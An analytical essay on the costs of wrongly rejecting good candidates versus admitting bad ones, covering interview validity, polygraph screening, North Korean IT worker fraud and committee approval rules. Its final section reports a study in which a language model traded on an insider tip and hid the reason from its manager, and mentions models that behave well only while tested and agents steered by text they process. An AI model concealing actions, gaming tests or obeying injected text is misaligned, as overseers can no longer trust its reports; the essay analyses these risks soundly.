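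| Ratio of L to G | Good candidates admitted, familiar background | Good candidates admitted, other backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 77% | 3.6% |

A good candidate from a familiar background is about 1.35 times as likely to get in as an equally good candidate from elsewhere at the lower bar, and about 21 times as likely at the higher bar. The employer applies the same standard to everyone, but a poor measure seldom provides enough evidence to clear a high bar, even for excellent people. The effect can reverse when nearly all applicants are good. If 90% of each group were good and L equalled G, the weak screen would reject about 0.35% of good candidates and the better one about 1.3%, because an employer with little evidence would admit almost everyone.

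Atwood makes a similar objection to hiring only people nobody doubts. He fears that interviewers feel surest about people who look, dress and speak as they do, so a rule that demands certainty favours those people even if nobody intends it. *Discrimination in Hiring* (Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2023) examined 48,755 newly hired salespeople at an American retailer and found that white, Black and Hispanic managers in the same store were all more likely to hire people of their own race. This is consistent with Atwood's concern, but the same pattern would appear whether managers judge applicants of their own race more accurately, prefer them or work better with them.

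An algorithm can make the problem worse. At the company Li and colleagues studied, Black and Hispanic applicants submitted 13% of the applications but received under 5% of the jobs, so the standard algorithm had few successful examples to learn from. It then selected even fewer of these applicants for interviews, which would leave it with little new evidence about them in the next round.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* proposes that regulators treat uneven error rates as warning signs. Law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, who wrote the paper, regard employers and other decision-makers as agents of the public who may put their own interests first. An employer pays for a bad hire but not for most of a rejected candidate's loss, so it may accept software that wrongly rejects many people. A large imbalance between the two kinds of error, or a large difference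 between social groups, would create a presumption that the decision-maker must disclose more about its system. The decision-maker could rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern.

Cofone and Strandburg sensibly don't treat the pattern as proof of illegal discrimination, since a high L can produce a large imbalance for legitimate reasons. The proposal also runs into the problem of unseen results, because a regulator can count how many people from each group an employer rejected but can't know how many of them were good unless someone gave them a chance. Requiring employers to interview a small random sample of rejected applicants would make the proposal much more workable.

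### Does a long queue make rejection cheap?

People who hire disagree about how much an organisation should worry about rejecting good candidates. Some point to the number of applicants. According to the World Economic Forum's *13 qualities Google looks for in job candidates* (2015), Google received about 2 million applications a year and hired about 4,000 people. If only 1% of the applicants, or 20,000 people, were excellent, Google could have rejected 80% of them and still filled every post with excellent people.

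Others answer that this overlooks how valuable a single person can be. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible, a user called poppinfresh accepts that a bad hire wastes salary and time and means another round of recruitment, but suspects that organisations are too cautious because they notice these losses and never see what a rejected candidate would have done. The benefits of a great hire can also keep growing for years, while an organisation can limit the harm from a bad hire by dismissing them.

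One commenter objected that the limit can be very distant, and described an organisation where a bad hire had stayed for decades. But the commenter's own employer could dismiss people after two or three months, so it took chances on doubtful candidates. One of its best employees had a history of disruptive arguments outside work, and the commenter would not have supported hiring that person if dismissal had been slow. Another reply distinguished jobs where adequate work achieves nearly everything from jobs where exceptional work achieves far more.

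That last distinction explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a research firm would gain $5 million more from one in 50 doubtful applicants than from continuing its search, and would lose $50,000 on each of the others before dismissing them. Hiring a doubtful applicant then gains the firm $51,000 on average, although 49 out of 50 fail. If the best applicant for a clerical job would add only $10,000, hiring with the same odds and losses would lose almost $49,000 on average. Neither calculation includes lasting damage, which a firm cannot limit by dismissing the person.

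Atwood favours a paid trial project before the final decision. He quotes an account of the software company Automattic, where every final candidate worked on real tasks for three to eight weeks, usually for 10 to 20 hours a week. A trial gives the company much better evidence about candidates it is unsure of, at a modest cost. However, a company that relies on trials may lose good candidates who have no free evenings.

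The queue protects an employer against random mistakes, but not against consistent ones. If an interviewer rejects a strong applicant because of an unlucky question, another strong applicant will probably apply soon, and the firm loses little. If the interviewer underrates everyone without a degree, the firm will turn away the best self-taught programmer in the queue, however many people are waiting. Google would have lost little by rejecting 80% of its excellent applicants at random, but it could have lost a great deal if the rejected applicants included nearly everyone with an ability its staff lacked.

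## What screening can and cannot detect

Employers who worry about either error need a screen that tells good candidates from bad ones, which is the fourth premise of Spolsky's argument. Psychologists have measured how well interviews and tests detect ordinary ability. Spies and thieves are much harder to detect because they are rare and some prepare for the screen.

### How well interviews and tests predict performance

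The usual measure of a screen is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, which is 0 for a useless screen and 1 for a perfect one. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. Unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like, average only 0.19. Tests of job knowledge average 0.40, and work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, average 0.33. Tests of general mental ability average 0.31, though newer data lower that figure to 0.23. Years of experience barely predict job performance, with a correlation of 0.07.

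These estimates are mostly lower than those psychologists had relied on since 1998, when Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated 0.54 for work samples and 0.38 for unstructured interviews. The difference comes largely from a statistical correction. A firm can observe the performance only of people it employs, and if it hired them for their high test scores, their scores vary less than applicants' scores. The correlation among employees then understates how well the test predicts applicants' performance, so researchers scaled it up. But in about 80% of the studies, the firm gave the test to existing staff it had chosen in other ways. Their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores, so the large correction was a mistake. Sackett and colleagues make no correction where they have no sound basis for estimating its size. Some psychologists think this choice is too subjective and makes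 mental ability tests look worse than they are.

The following results show what a correlation means for hiring. They assume 1,000 applicants, the better half of whom count as good, and bell curves for both scores and performance.

| Screen | Correlation | Good people among the top 500 scorers | Good people among the top 100 scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 250 | 50 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 280 | 63 |
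| Work sample | 0.33 | 304 | 73 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 319 | 79 |
| Typical combination of methods | 0.47 | 328 | 82 |

A firm that hires 500 of these people after structured interviews admits 64% of the good candidates and 36% of the bad ones. This is slightly worse than the weak screen in the earlier examples, which admitted 69% of the good candidates and 31% of the bad ones. If the firm hires only the top 100, it gets 21 bad hires and turns away 421 of the 500 good candidates.

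Few applicants can therefore clear a high bar on an interview alone. When L is 9G and the bar is 0.90, only about three applicants in 1,000 do well enough in a structured interview, and practically nobody could in an unstructured one. An interviewer who feels 90% sure of someone after an unstructured interview is probably overconfident, unless most of the applicants were good to begin with.

In many jobs most applicants are acceptable, because a below-average worker seldom does net harm. If only the worst tenth of applicants count as bad, about 61% of all applicants clear the same bar, a 0.90 probability of being good, in a structured interview, and about 5% of those admitted are bad. An hour's interview is useful here because it halves the share of bad people from 10% while still admitting most applicants.

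These correlations are averages, and they vary widely between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, a structured interview has a correlation below 0.18, which is worse than the average unstructured interview. Sackett and colleagues find that the best methods are usually specific to the job, but work samples and knowledge tests don't suit beginners the employer plans to train. Structured interviews also produce a smaller average gap between Black and white candidates than mental ability tests do (0.23 standard deviations against 0.79). An employer who replaces unstructured interviews with structured ones can therefore expect fewer errors of both kinds.

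### AI-written applications and AI-led interviews

Candidates can now use AI to write their applications, so a carefully tailored cover letter is a less useful signal than it was. Writing one used to take time, which suggested that the applicant was capable and wanted that particular job. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work. They found that employers would pay noticeably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but only before AI writing tools became available.

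Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market to estimate what would happen if written applications carried no information. In their simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In practice, employers could respond by relying on other evidence, such as a short paid task. But the simulation illustrates how a screen can become less accurate even when the employer changes nothing, so that the employer both rejects more good candidates and hires more bad ones.

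AI can also conduct interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel report an experiment with 70,000 applicants, mainly for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every case. Applicants assigned to the AI interview received 12% more job offers than those assigned to a human and were 18% more likely to start work. The share of all applicants who were still in the job after 30 days was 17% higher in the AI group.

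Because job starts and 30-day survival rose by nearly the same proportion, the additional hires were probably about as likely to stay as the others. This suggests that some of the people recruiters turned away after ordinary interviews were worth hiring. Jabarian and Henkel also found that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision. But staying for a month is a crude test of a worker and would not reveal a careful fraudster. Sackett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were still waiting for evidence on how well AI-based assessments predict job performance. Neither of these two experiences settles the question.

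### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Security agencies face a different problem from ordinary employers, because almost everyone they test is loyal. The National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. All 10,000 take a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy's result looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee's 90% of the time. The Council thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate.

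The agency has to decide how suspicious a result must be before it flags someone.

| | Flags people readily | Flags people only on stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of flagged people who are loyal | 99.5% | 95% |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

In the first column, the agency catches most of the spies but cannot tell them apart from the 1,598 loyal people who also failed. In the second, it misses eight out of ten spies but classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, so reporting only overall accuracy could make this policy look excellent.

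The low base rate causes most of the difficulty. The National Research Council compared two uses of a somewhat less accurate test, with an index of 0.80, set to catch half of the guilty. If investigators give it to criminal suspects who have a 50% chance of being guilty, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty. If an agency gives it to employees, one in 1,000 of whom is guilty, someone who fails has a 0.4% chance of being guilty. People who have seen a polygraph help solve crimes may expect far too much of it in screening.

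Even a much better test could still flag more loyal employees than spies. In the first column, half of the flagged people would be spies only if the test flagged eight of the 9,990 loyal employees instead of 1,598.

### When to act on a failed test

Suppose the agency dismisses everyone it flags. L is now the harm a spy would do by staying, and G is the value of keeping a loyal employee. With the first threshold, the agency avoids 8L and gives up 1,598G, so the dismissals are worthwhile only if L is more than about 200G. The bar leads to the same result, because a flagged person has a 99.5% chance of being loyal, which is below L/(L+G) only when L exceeds about 200G.

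With the second threshold, the agency avoids a loss of 2L and gives up 39G, so dismissing everyone flagged is worthwhile only if L is above 19.5G. The first threshold catches six more spies, but the agency would also dismiss 1,559 more loyal people, or about 260 for each additional spy. It should therefore prefer the first threshold's longer list only when L exceeds about 260G. If L is 200G, for example, dismissing everyone on the longer list gains almost nothing, while dismissing everyone on the shorter list gains 361G.

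Some spies do 200G worth of harm. If a loyal clerk is worth $50,000 more to an agency than a replacement, 200G is $10 million, and stolen plans for a weapon could easily cost more. But 200G is $1 billion for a scientist worth $5 million to a weapons laboratory. The people with access to the most damaging secrets are often the hardest to replace, so G tends to rise with L.

The agency can investigate the people who fail instead of dismissing them. At $20,000 per investigation, checking all 1,606 would cost about $32 million, or $4 million for each of the eight spies, assuming the investigators identify every spy. The National Research Council advised agencies that insist on using the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. It added that doctors who screen healthy people with an imperfect test usually have a more accurate second test for those who test positive, while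 polygraph examiners have none.

The polygraph may also discourage potential spies from applying and push others to confess, because people fear failing it whether or not it is accurate. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a polygraph test than when attached to a fake machine they believe works.

The National Research Council's greater worry was that officials would trust the results. Under the second threshold, an employee who passes still has about a 1 in 1,245 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test, so passing is little reason to relax other precautions. The Council warned that overconfident officials might relax them anyway, and might also spend money on the polygraph that would achieve more elsewhere. Screening can then leave an agency less safe than no screening, even if every dismissal it leads to is justified.

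Agencies also lose good staff because of the test. Some loyal employees fail it and come under suspicion, others resign because they expect to fail, and some people with scarce skills never apply. The National Research Council counts these losses themselves as threats to national security. A table of test results omits the people who avoid the test, so the true cost of the first threshold is higher than 1,598G.

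### People who turn after joining

Even a perfect test of intentions on the first day would miss most known malicious insiders. In an NPSA study of insider cases, employees who joined without malicious intent committed three-quarters of the harmful acts. Martin and Mercer likewise report that most known insiders became active after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common.

American research on spies is consistent with this. Fischer's *Espionage*, a 1990s article from the US Defense Department's security institute, describes Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 convicted or admitted offenders. None of them had taken a position of trust in order to spy. A separate database covered 117 Americans involved in espionage since the Second World War. Of the 116 whose route into spying was known, 63% had volunteered, usually by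 approaching a foreign government, and foreign intelligence services had recruited 22%. Money was the main apparent motive in about half the cases, although almost half of those whose payments were known had received nothing.

The former spies in these samples have reasons to present themselves as people who went astray, and the most skilful infiltrators may never be caught. In the database, the authorities intercepted 44% of volunteers before they could do damage but only 7% of recruited spies. Undetected cases may therefore include more professionals than the known ones do. The samples also leave out infiltrators whom employers rejected at the start. Because the three-quarters figure describes only people who got past existing screens, we can't conclude from it that removing those screens would add little harm.

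The known warning signs are weak predictors of who will become a spy. Fischer reports that 39 of the 117 offenders had abused drugs or alcohol. If 10% of staff have such a problem, and one in 1,000 staff is or will become a spy, about one in 300 of those with the problem will be a spy. Rejecting all of them would turn away about 300 loyal people for each spy avoided, a worse ratio than the polygraph's. The National Research Council found neither an explicit theory nor evidence connecting past conduct such as drug use with a different kind of future conduct such as revealing secrets.

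The same warning sign is more useful after someone has joined, because the employer can respond with something milder than rejection. Fischer recommends continuing evaluation of staff and asks colleagues to step in when someone is struggling, by talking to them, arranging counselling or reporting a concern in confidence. Offering help to 300 people with a drinking problem does most of them some good, even if none would ever have become a spy.

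### Candidates who respond to the screen

The examples so far treat the share of bad candidates as fixed, but an infiltrator decides whether to apply. If p is the chance of passing the screen, B is what the infiltrator gains from a place inside and c is the cost of trying, applying is worthwhile when

pB > c.

An infiltrator who expects to gain $100,000 from a job and spends $500 on each application will apply wherever the chance of being hired is above 0.5%. If an employer improves its screening so that this chance falls from 20% to 5%, it will admit a quarter as many infiltrators but deter none of them. It can deter them by making it harder to apply, for instance by requiring candidates to appear in person, or by reducing what they can gain, for instance by giving new staff little that is worth stealing. Making it harder to apply also burdens honest candidates, and those with other offers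 may not apply.

Rejection is as cheap for the infiltrator as Spolsky thinks it is for a good programmer. Someone with a 5% chance at each of 50 employers, independently, has a 92% chance of getting at least one job, because

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

To keep that chance below 10%, each of the 50 employers would need a screen that infiltrators pass only about 0.2% of the time. Together, the employers are therefore much more exposed than any one of them might think from its own rejection rate.

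Repeated attempts also raise infiltrators' share of applications. If employers accept a good candidate 30% of the time, that person finds a job after an average of 3.3 applications. An infiltrator with a 5% chance needs an average of 20. If one job-seeker in 1,000 is an infiltrator, about six applications in 1,000 come from infiltrators, so an employer who used the share among job-seekers as its base rate would underestimate the true rate by a factor of six.

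If employers share what they learn, a rejection by one makes rejection by others more likely. Had Baylor promptly warned other hospitals about Duntsch, they could have turned him away. Sharing warnings makes it harder for an infiltrator to keep trying, but it also spreads mistakes about innocent people, and it fails if the infiltrator returns under another name. Some candidates, whether people or AI models, can also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

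### North Korean IT workers

North Korea has used this kind of repeated application on a large scale. Its workers take remote computing jobs under stolen or false identities, often with the help of people in the United States, and send their earnings to the government. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced actions against schemes that had affected more than 70 American companies, including charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 computer devices. Prosecutors said one group earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). That averages roughly $43,000 per company.

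The gains are large enough for fraudulent applicants to tolerate many rejections. On October 28 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on six workers who, it said, had together earned at least $750,000 since 2025, or about $125,000 each. CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* reports that the whole operation brought in hundreds of millions of dollars. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports the Treasury's statement that a North Korean company had helped workers use AI when trying to get hired. Such help could make each application easier and more likely to succeed.

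Earnings are a poor measure of what the employers lost, because some of the workers presumably did the work they were paid for. The most detailed official account of losses comes from the Justice Department, which in June 2025 described a scheme that had used the identities of over 80 people to place workers at more than 100 American companies. It alleged that the companies lost at least $3 million to legal fees, computer network repairs and other costs. That averages about $30,000 per company, similar to the cost of an ordinary bad hire.

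Some losses were much larger. In a separate indictment, prosecutors allege that two workers stole virtual currency worth about $175,000 from a Serbian company and $740,000 from one in Atlanta. A worker in the larger scheme allegedly took export-controlled technical data on military technology from a California defence contractor. Nobody has published an estimate of what that theft cost. The people whose identities the workers used also suffered, and so may anyone North Korea threatens with weapons the money helped to buy. Employers' accounts don't include these harms. Courts have yet to test most of these allegations, although some of the Americans who helped the workers have pleaded guilty.

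The two currency thefts also show how little a worker's time on the job can prove. The workers joined in about December 2020 and May 2021, and prosecutors date the thefts to February and March 2022, nine months or more after each was hired. By then both had gained enough trust to work on projects with access to the money, so a three-month trial period would have caught neither. The Serbian company had also hired another North Korean on the recommendation of the first, so a colleague's reference, normally useful evidence about a candidate, came from an infiltrator.

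A higher bar for programming ability would not have kept these workers out, since a skilled infiltrator can pass a programming test without cheating. Their identity distinguished them from other applicants. In November 2025 the FBI asked companies to improve how they vet remote workers, according to the Justice Department. Identity checks also produce false alarms. If one applicant in 1,000 is an infiltrator, a check that catches 80% of infiltrators and wrongly flags 1% of honest people will flag about 12 honest applicants for each infiltrator it catches.

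The employer doesn't have to reject those 12 people, because unlike a polygraph examiner, it has a good second test, which is to meet them and examine their documents. If each meeting costs $500, finding one infiltrator costs about $6,700, well below the average loss of $30,000 in the 2025 case.

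## How many people should have to approve

An employer that cannot find a better screen can often improve its decisions by having a second person judge each candidate. It then needs a rule for when the two judges disagree.

### Two reviewers

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz compare two approval rules for organisations that choose investment projects, and the same arithmetic works for candidates. In what they call a hierarchy, two reviewers must both approve. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve alone, so a candidate the first reviewer rejects gets a second chance.

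Let p be the probability that a reviewer approves a candidate of a given kind, and suppose that the two reviewers err independently. The hierarchy then admits a share p² of such candidates. The polyarchy admits the share p that the first reviewer approves, plus the share (1 − p)p that the first rejects and the second approves, for a total of p(2 − p). If each reviewer approves 80% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, the results are as follows.

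| | Good candidates admitted | Bad candidates admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy (both must approve) | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy (either may approve) | 96% | 51% |

Changing from the polyarchy to the hierarchy keeps out another 42% of the bad candidates, but also another 32% of the good ones. If π is the share of good candidates in the pool, the hierarchy is better when

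0.42(1 − π)L > 0.32πG,

so L/G must exceed about 0.76 × π/(1 − π). The last factor is the ratio of good candidates to bad ones. When half the pool is good, the hierarchy is better as long as L is more than about three-quarters of G. When 90% of the pool is good, L has to be nearly seven times G.

Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two rules differ only when the reviewers disagree. With these reviewers, 42% of bad candidates and 32% of good ones get a split decision, so a split is slight evidence against a candidate. Stricter reviewers, who approve 50% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, would disagree about 50% of the good and 18% of the bad. A split would then count in the candidate's favour, and the hierarchy would be better only if L/G exceeded 2.8 times the ratio of good to bad candidates.

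A second reviewer can make decisions worse if the organisation picks the wrong approval rule. Suppose that 90% of candidates are good and L equals G. With one reviewer, the organisation gains an average of 0.69G per candidate. Adding a second raises this to 0.81G if either reviewer's approval is enough, but lowers it to 0.57G if both must approve.

### Spolsky's six interviewers

In Joel on Software, Spolsky recommends that at least six people interview everyone a company hires, and he would reject a candidate if two of them object. He had heard of companies that let any single interviewer reject a candidate. He thought this was "a little bit too aggressive", although he would probably give senior staff that power.

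His rule requires five approvals out of six. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed rules of this kind, in which a committee of n members accepts a project if at least k approve. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explains that the best k is the smallest number of approvals at which accepting the project brings a net gain on average.

With the same reviewers as before, each approval multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 0.80/0.30, or about 2.67, and each objection multiplies them by 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. If half the pool is good, a candidate with five approvals and one objection has odds of about 39 to 1, and admitting them is worthwhile if L is less than about 39G. A candidate with four approvals and two objections has odds of about 4 to 1. Spolsky's rule is therefore best when L is between about 4G and 39G.

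| Approvals required out of six | Good candidates admitted | Bad candidates admitted | Best when L/G is between (half the pool good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 26% | 0.05 and 0.4 |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 0.4 and 4 |
| 5 (Spolsky's rule) | 66% | 1.1% | 4 and 39 |
| 6 (a single veto) | 26% | 0.07% | 39 and 360 |

Suppose L is 10G and the company interviews 1,000 people. It gains 273G with Spolsky's rule, 127G with a single veto and 98G by requiring four approvals. If only one applicant in five is good, the range of L for which his rule is best falls to about 1G to 10G, which probably includes many ordinary jobs. He was right to be wary of the single veto, which rejects nearly three-quarters of the good candidates and is worthwhile only when a bad admission would be extremely harmful.

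A company with a different number of interviewers shouldn't copy the two-objection rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that the number of approvals required should rise with the size of the committee, but by less than one for each extra member. If a company has 12 interviewers and half the candidates are good, letting two objections block a candidate is the best rule only if L is more than about 1,500G.

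These reviewers are also better than many real ones. In the earlier example, a structured interview admitted 64% of good candidates and 36% of bad ones. Under Spolsky's rule, six interviewers that accurate would admit 30% of good candidates and 2.5% of bad ones, and the gain from 1,000 people would drop from 273G to 23G.

In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) ran the first large test of the theory, using about 153,000 stock purchases by 609 mutual funds. Funds that let any one manager buy a stock bought about 26 stocks a quarter, while those whose managers had to agree bought about 16. As the theory predicts, the funds that required agreement bought fewer bad stocks but missed more good ones. Neither group chose better overall. We would expect this if hardly anyone can predict stock prices, because a voting rule can't give voters knowledge they lack.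 Csaszar compared each fund with random portfolios of the same size, so the pattern could also mean that committees prefer stocks whose prices swing less in either direction.

### The cost of reviewers' time

Interviewing 1,000 candidates six times each would take 6,000 interviews. Spolsky suggests ending a candidate's interviews after two objections, since later ones cannot change the result. With the reviewers in the table, a bad candidate would have 2.8 interviews on average and a good one 5.4. If half the candidates are good, the company needs about 4,100 interviews instead of 6,000 and makes the same decisions.

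Additional interviewers add less and less. With L at 10G, three interviewers using their best rule (all must approve) gain 121G from 1,000 candidates. Going from three to six adds 152G, or about 5% of G for each extra interview if every candidate completes every interview. Going from six to 12, with eight approvals required, adds 143G, or 2.4% of G for each extra interview. Perfect decisions would add only 84G more.

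Sah and Stiglitz note that a large enough committee would make perfect decisions if its members erred independently and the organisation required a suitable number of approvals, k, but cost prevents this. Reviewing candidates one after another saves interviews, but it takes longer, and the best candidates may accept another job in the meantime.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers err independently. Suppose all six interviewers form the same opinion of one candidate in five, perhaps because they read the same misleading reference. Each interviewer still approves 80% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones overall. Spolsky's rule now admits 6.9% of bad candidates instead of 1.1%. With L at 10G and half the pool good, the gain of 273G becomes a loss of about 2G.

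A stricter rule doesn't help. If the company gave every interviewer a veto, it would still admit 6.1% of the bad candidates, because nearly all of those admitted are people all six interviewers misjudge in the same way. It would also admit only 37% of the good ones, and its loss would grow to 118G. The company would do better to replace one interview with a different kind of evidence, such as a work sample or a document check.

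A recruiter once told Spolsky, just before an interview, that he was going to love the candidate. Spolsky made excuses for the candidate's poor answers and voted to hire, but every other interviewer voted no. If the recruiter had spoken to all six interviewers, they might all have made the same mistake. Spolsky now advises interviewers to ignore recruiters and not to discuss a candidate with each other until they have each decided.

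According to Sah, this precaution helps because people who interpret evidence together tend to move towards the group's view, even when they gain nothing by conforming. But keeping reviewers apart also stops them from sharing useful information, such as one interviewer's discovery that a candidate's degree is fake. A company can get most of both benefits by having interviewers write down their votes and reasons before they meet, then letting them change their votes when someone presents a new fact.

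### How reviewers respond to the rule

Reviewers may also vote differently when the number of approvals required changes. Piezunka and Schilke give an example in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson wanted to make more investments, so it let a single partner's yes vote approve one. The partners became much less willing to vote yes, and the change did not have the desired effect.

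Piezunka and Schilke then ran an experiment with 140 business students, who voted in small teams on whether to invest in nine young companies. Some teams invested if one member voted yes, while others needed two yes votes. Students voted to invest in an average of 2.86 companies when one yes vote was enough and 3.89 when two were needed.

Students voted yes more often under the two-vote rule, which offset a large part of the rule's effect. Suppose a team has five members who vote independently and are equally likely to support each company. At the first group's approval rate, the team would invest in about 85% of companies under the one-vote rule and 51% under the two-vote rule. At the students' higher approval rate, it would invest in 72% under the two-vote rule.

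This behaviour can be sensible. When one yes vote is enough, a member's yes changes the result only if everyone else has voted no, which is a reason to doubt one's own favourable opinion. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, likewise find that reviewers who choose their own standards set them higher when one approval is enough (a polyarchy) than when every reviewer must approve (a hierarchy). An employer that adds a second signature to make hiring stricter should therefore expect each signatory to become more lenient. Both may become too lenient if each assumes that the other will check the candidate carefully.

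### Reviewers who fear blame

Sah and Stiglitz left incentives out of their 1985 model to show that organisations would make these errors even if everybody wanted the best result. Real reviewers also have careers to consider, and colleagues seldom blame them for wrongful rejections, which usually go unnoticed.

Suppose a firm's L is 4G, so its bar is 0.80. If a reviewer expects so much blame for a bad hire that it feels like a loss of 20G, their own bar is about 0.95. The reviewer will reject a candidate with a 90% chance of being good, and the firm will miss out on an average gain of 0.5G.

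The voting rule determines how much damage one fearful reviewer does. If one of Spolsky's six interviewers objects to everyone, the other five must all approve, and the share of good candidates who get in falls from 66% to 33%. If any interviewer can veto a candidate, the company hires nobody. Spolsky's exception for senior staff has the same weakness, because a senior person who is afraid of blame can single-handedly stop all hiring.

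The problem is more serious when every interviewer is cautious. Suppose each approves only 50% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, perhaps because they follow Spolsky's instruction to say no whenever they have doubts. His five-approval rule then admits only 11% of the good candidates. If the company required three approvals, it would admit 66% of the good and 1.6% of the bad, almost the same rates as the original interviewers achieve under his rule. A company that asks each interviewer to be strict and also requires near-unanimity is applying the same caution twice. Piezunka and Schilke's results suggest that lowering the number of approvals may make the interviewers stricter still, so the company should check how they vote after the change.

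### The law of negligent hiring

Employers in the United States have a particular legal reason to fear bad hires, because a person injured by an employee can sue the employer for negligent hiring. The details vary between states, but the claimant generally has to show that the employee was unfit for the job, that the employer knew this or would have discovered it by taking reasonable care, and that hiring the person led to a foreseeable injury. The claim can succeed even if the employee was acting outside the scope of the job, for example by assaulting a customer.

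In the 1983 Minnesota case Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments, an apartment manager used a passkey to enter a tenant's home and raped her. His employer had not properly checked his background, which included a conviction for armed robbery. The state's supreme court upheld the verdict against the employer. It held that the more risk a job creates for other people, the more thoroughly an employer must investigate the person it hires, so someone who will hold the keys to people's homes needs a more careful check than someone who will work on a production line.

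Employers respond by checking criminal records, contacting former employers and keeping proof that they did so. Some refuse anyone with a serious conviction, although a blanket ban can break discrimination law. Texas and some other states have limited lawsuits that rely only on an employee's criminal record, partly to make employers more willing to hire people with convictions.

The law makes employers count injuries to other people in L, but a rejected candidate who would have done well usually has no claim unless the employer broke some other law. Liability can also exaggerate the difference between two candidates. Suppose an applicant with an old conviction has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million injury and an applicant without one has a 0.5% chance. If the injured person could win a negligent hiring case only over the first applicant, choosing the second saves the employer an expected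 $10,000 but reduces the expected harm to customers by only $5,000.

In principle, an employer that takes reasonable care should win in court even if an employee later hurts someone. But a lawsuit is expensive and brings bad publicity even when the employer wins, and a jury that already knows about the injury may think the warning signs were more obvious than they were at the time. A cautious personnel department may therefore reject people it could legally have hired.

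### Reasons to approve too readily

Others involved have the opposite incentive. A manager with an urgent vacancy deals with the empty post every day, but may have moved to another job by the time a bad hire does the most damage. If the firm's L is 4G and the manager expects to bear only a quarter of it, the manager's bar is 0.50 instead of 0.80. The manager then expects to benefit from hiring a candidate with a 60% chance of being good, but the firm loses G on average.

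Spolsky's panel gives some protection against this, because at least five of the six interviewers are programmers who would work alongside the new hire. They would have to fix a bad colleague's bugs, so they would bear part of the loss. An employer can protect itself further by having someone other than the manager who needs the post filled choose the interviewers.

A former employer that wants a bad employee to leave quietly, as Baylor did with Duntsch, has an even stronger reason to give a good reference. If former employers praise 95% of good employees and 90% of bad ones, praise raises a candidate's chance of being good from 50% to only 51%. Many companies confirm only employment dates and job titles because they fear a former employee will sue them for defamation. The new employer will usually learn more from someone who worked with the candidate and has nothing to gain from the move.

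## Giving AI agents access to an organisation's systems

An organisation that lets an AI agent read its files, send its email or change its software makes the agent an insider. The organisation can make the same two mistakes as an employer, and the bar is still L/(L+G). But it has different evidence about the candidate, and its mistakes cause different kinds of losses.

### How AI insiders resemble human ones

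Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders on five characteristics that vary between known human cases.

| Characteristic | Human insiders | AI insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Some know that what they do is illicit and harmful, others don't | Harmful behaviour may come from the design or the instructions, or emerge without either |
| Outside influence | A hostile state or criminal may direct or coerce them | An outsider may manipulate them, for example through text they process |
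| Concealment | Capable ones hide, so organisations underestimate the problem | They may be harder to detect, because they are fast and unfamiliar |
| Timing | Most known cases turned after joining | The tendency may exist at the start or appear after new data, changed instructions or tampering |
| Access | It tends to grow as people change jobs and keep old permissions | It is often large from the start, and can grow in the same way |

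Intention is the hardest of these to apply to AI agents. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model managing investments received an insider tip, traded on it, and hid the reason from its manager. They suggest that the model may not have intended to deceive. A person who hears that management disapproves of insider trading understands that they shouldn't do it, but this may not be obvious to a language model. That could explain the trade, but it explains the concealment less well, because a model that didn't realise the disapproval meant it shouldn't make the trade would have had no reason to leave the tip out of its reports.

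Martin and Mercer also argue that misleading answers from language models are not scheming, because the models lack consciousness in the human sense. They had written in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter RUSI article from the same year, that researchers had already found some models capable of scheming. An organisation can leave this question open, but it needs to know whether an agent's reports omit things that matter.

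Outside influence is a more serious problem with agents than with employees. A foreign intelligence service may need months to recruit a clerk, who might report the approach. A stranger can start directing an agent in the time it takes the agent to process one document, and the same document may affect every agent that receives it.

Agents can also change more abruptly than people do. A supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, which is like replacing an employee with a new candidate under the same name. Martin and Mercer warn that new risks may develop if the organisation examines the upgrade less carefully than it examined the original.

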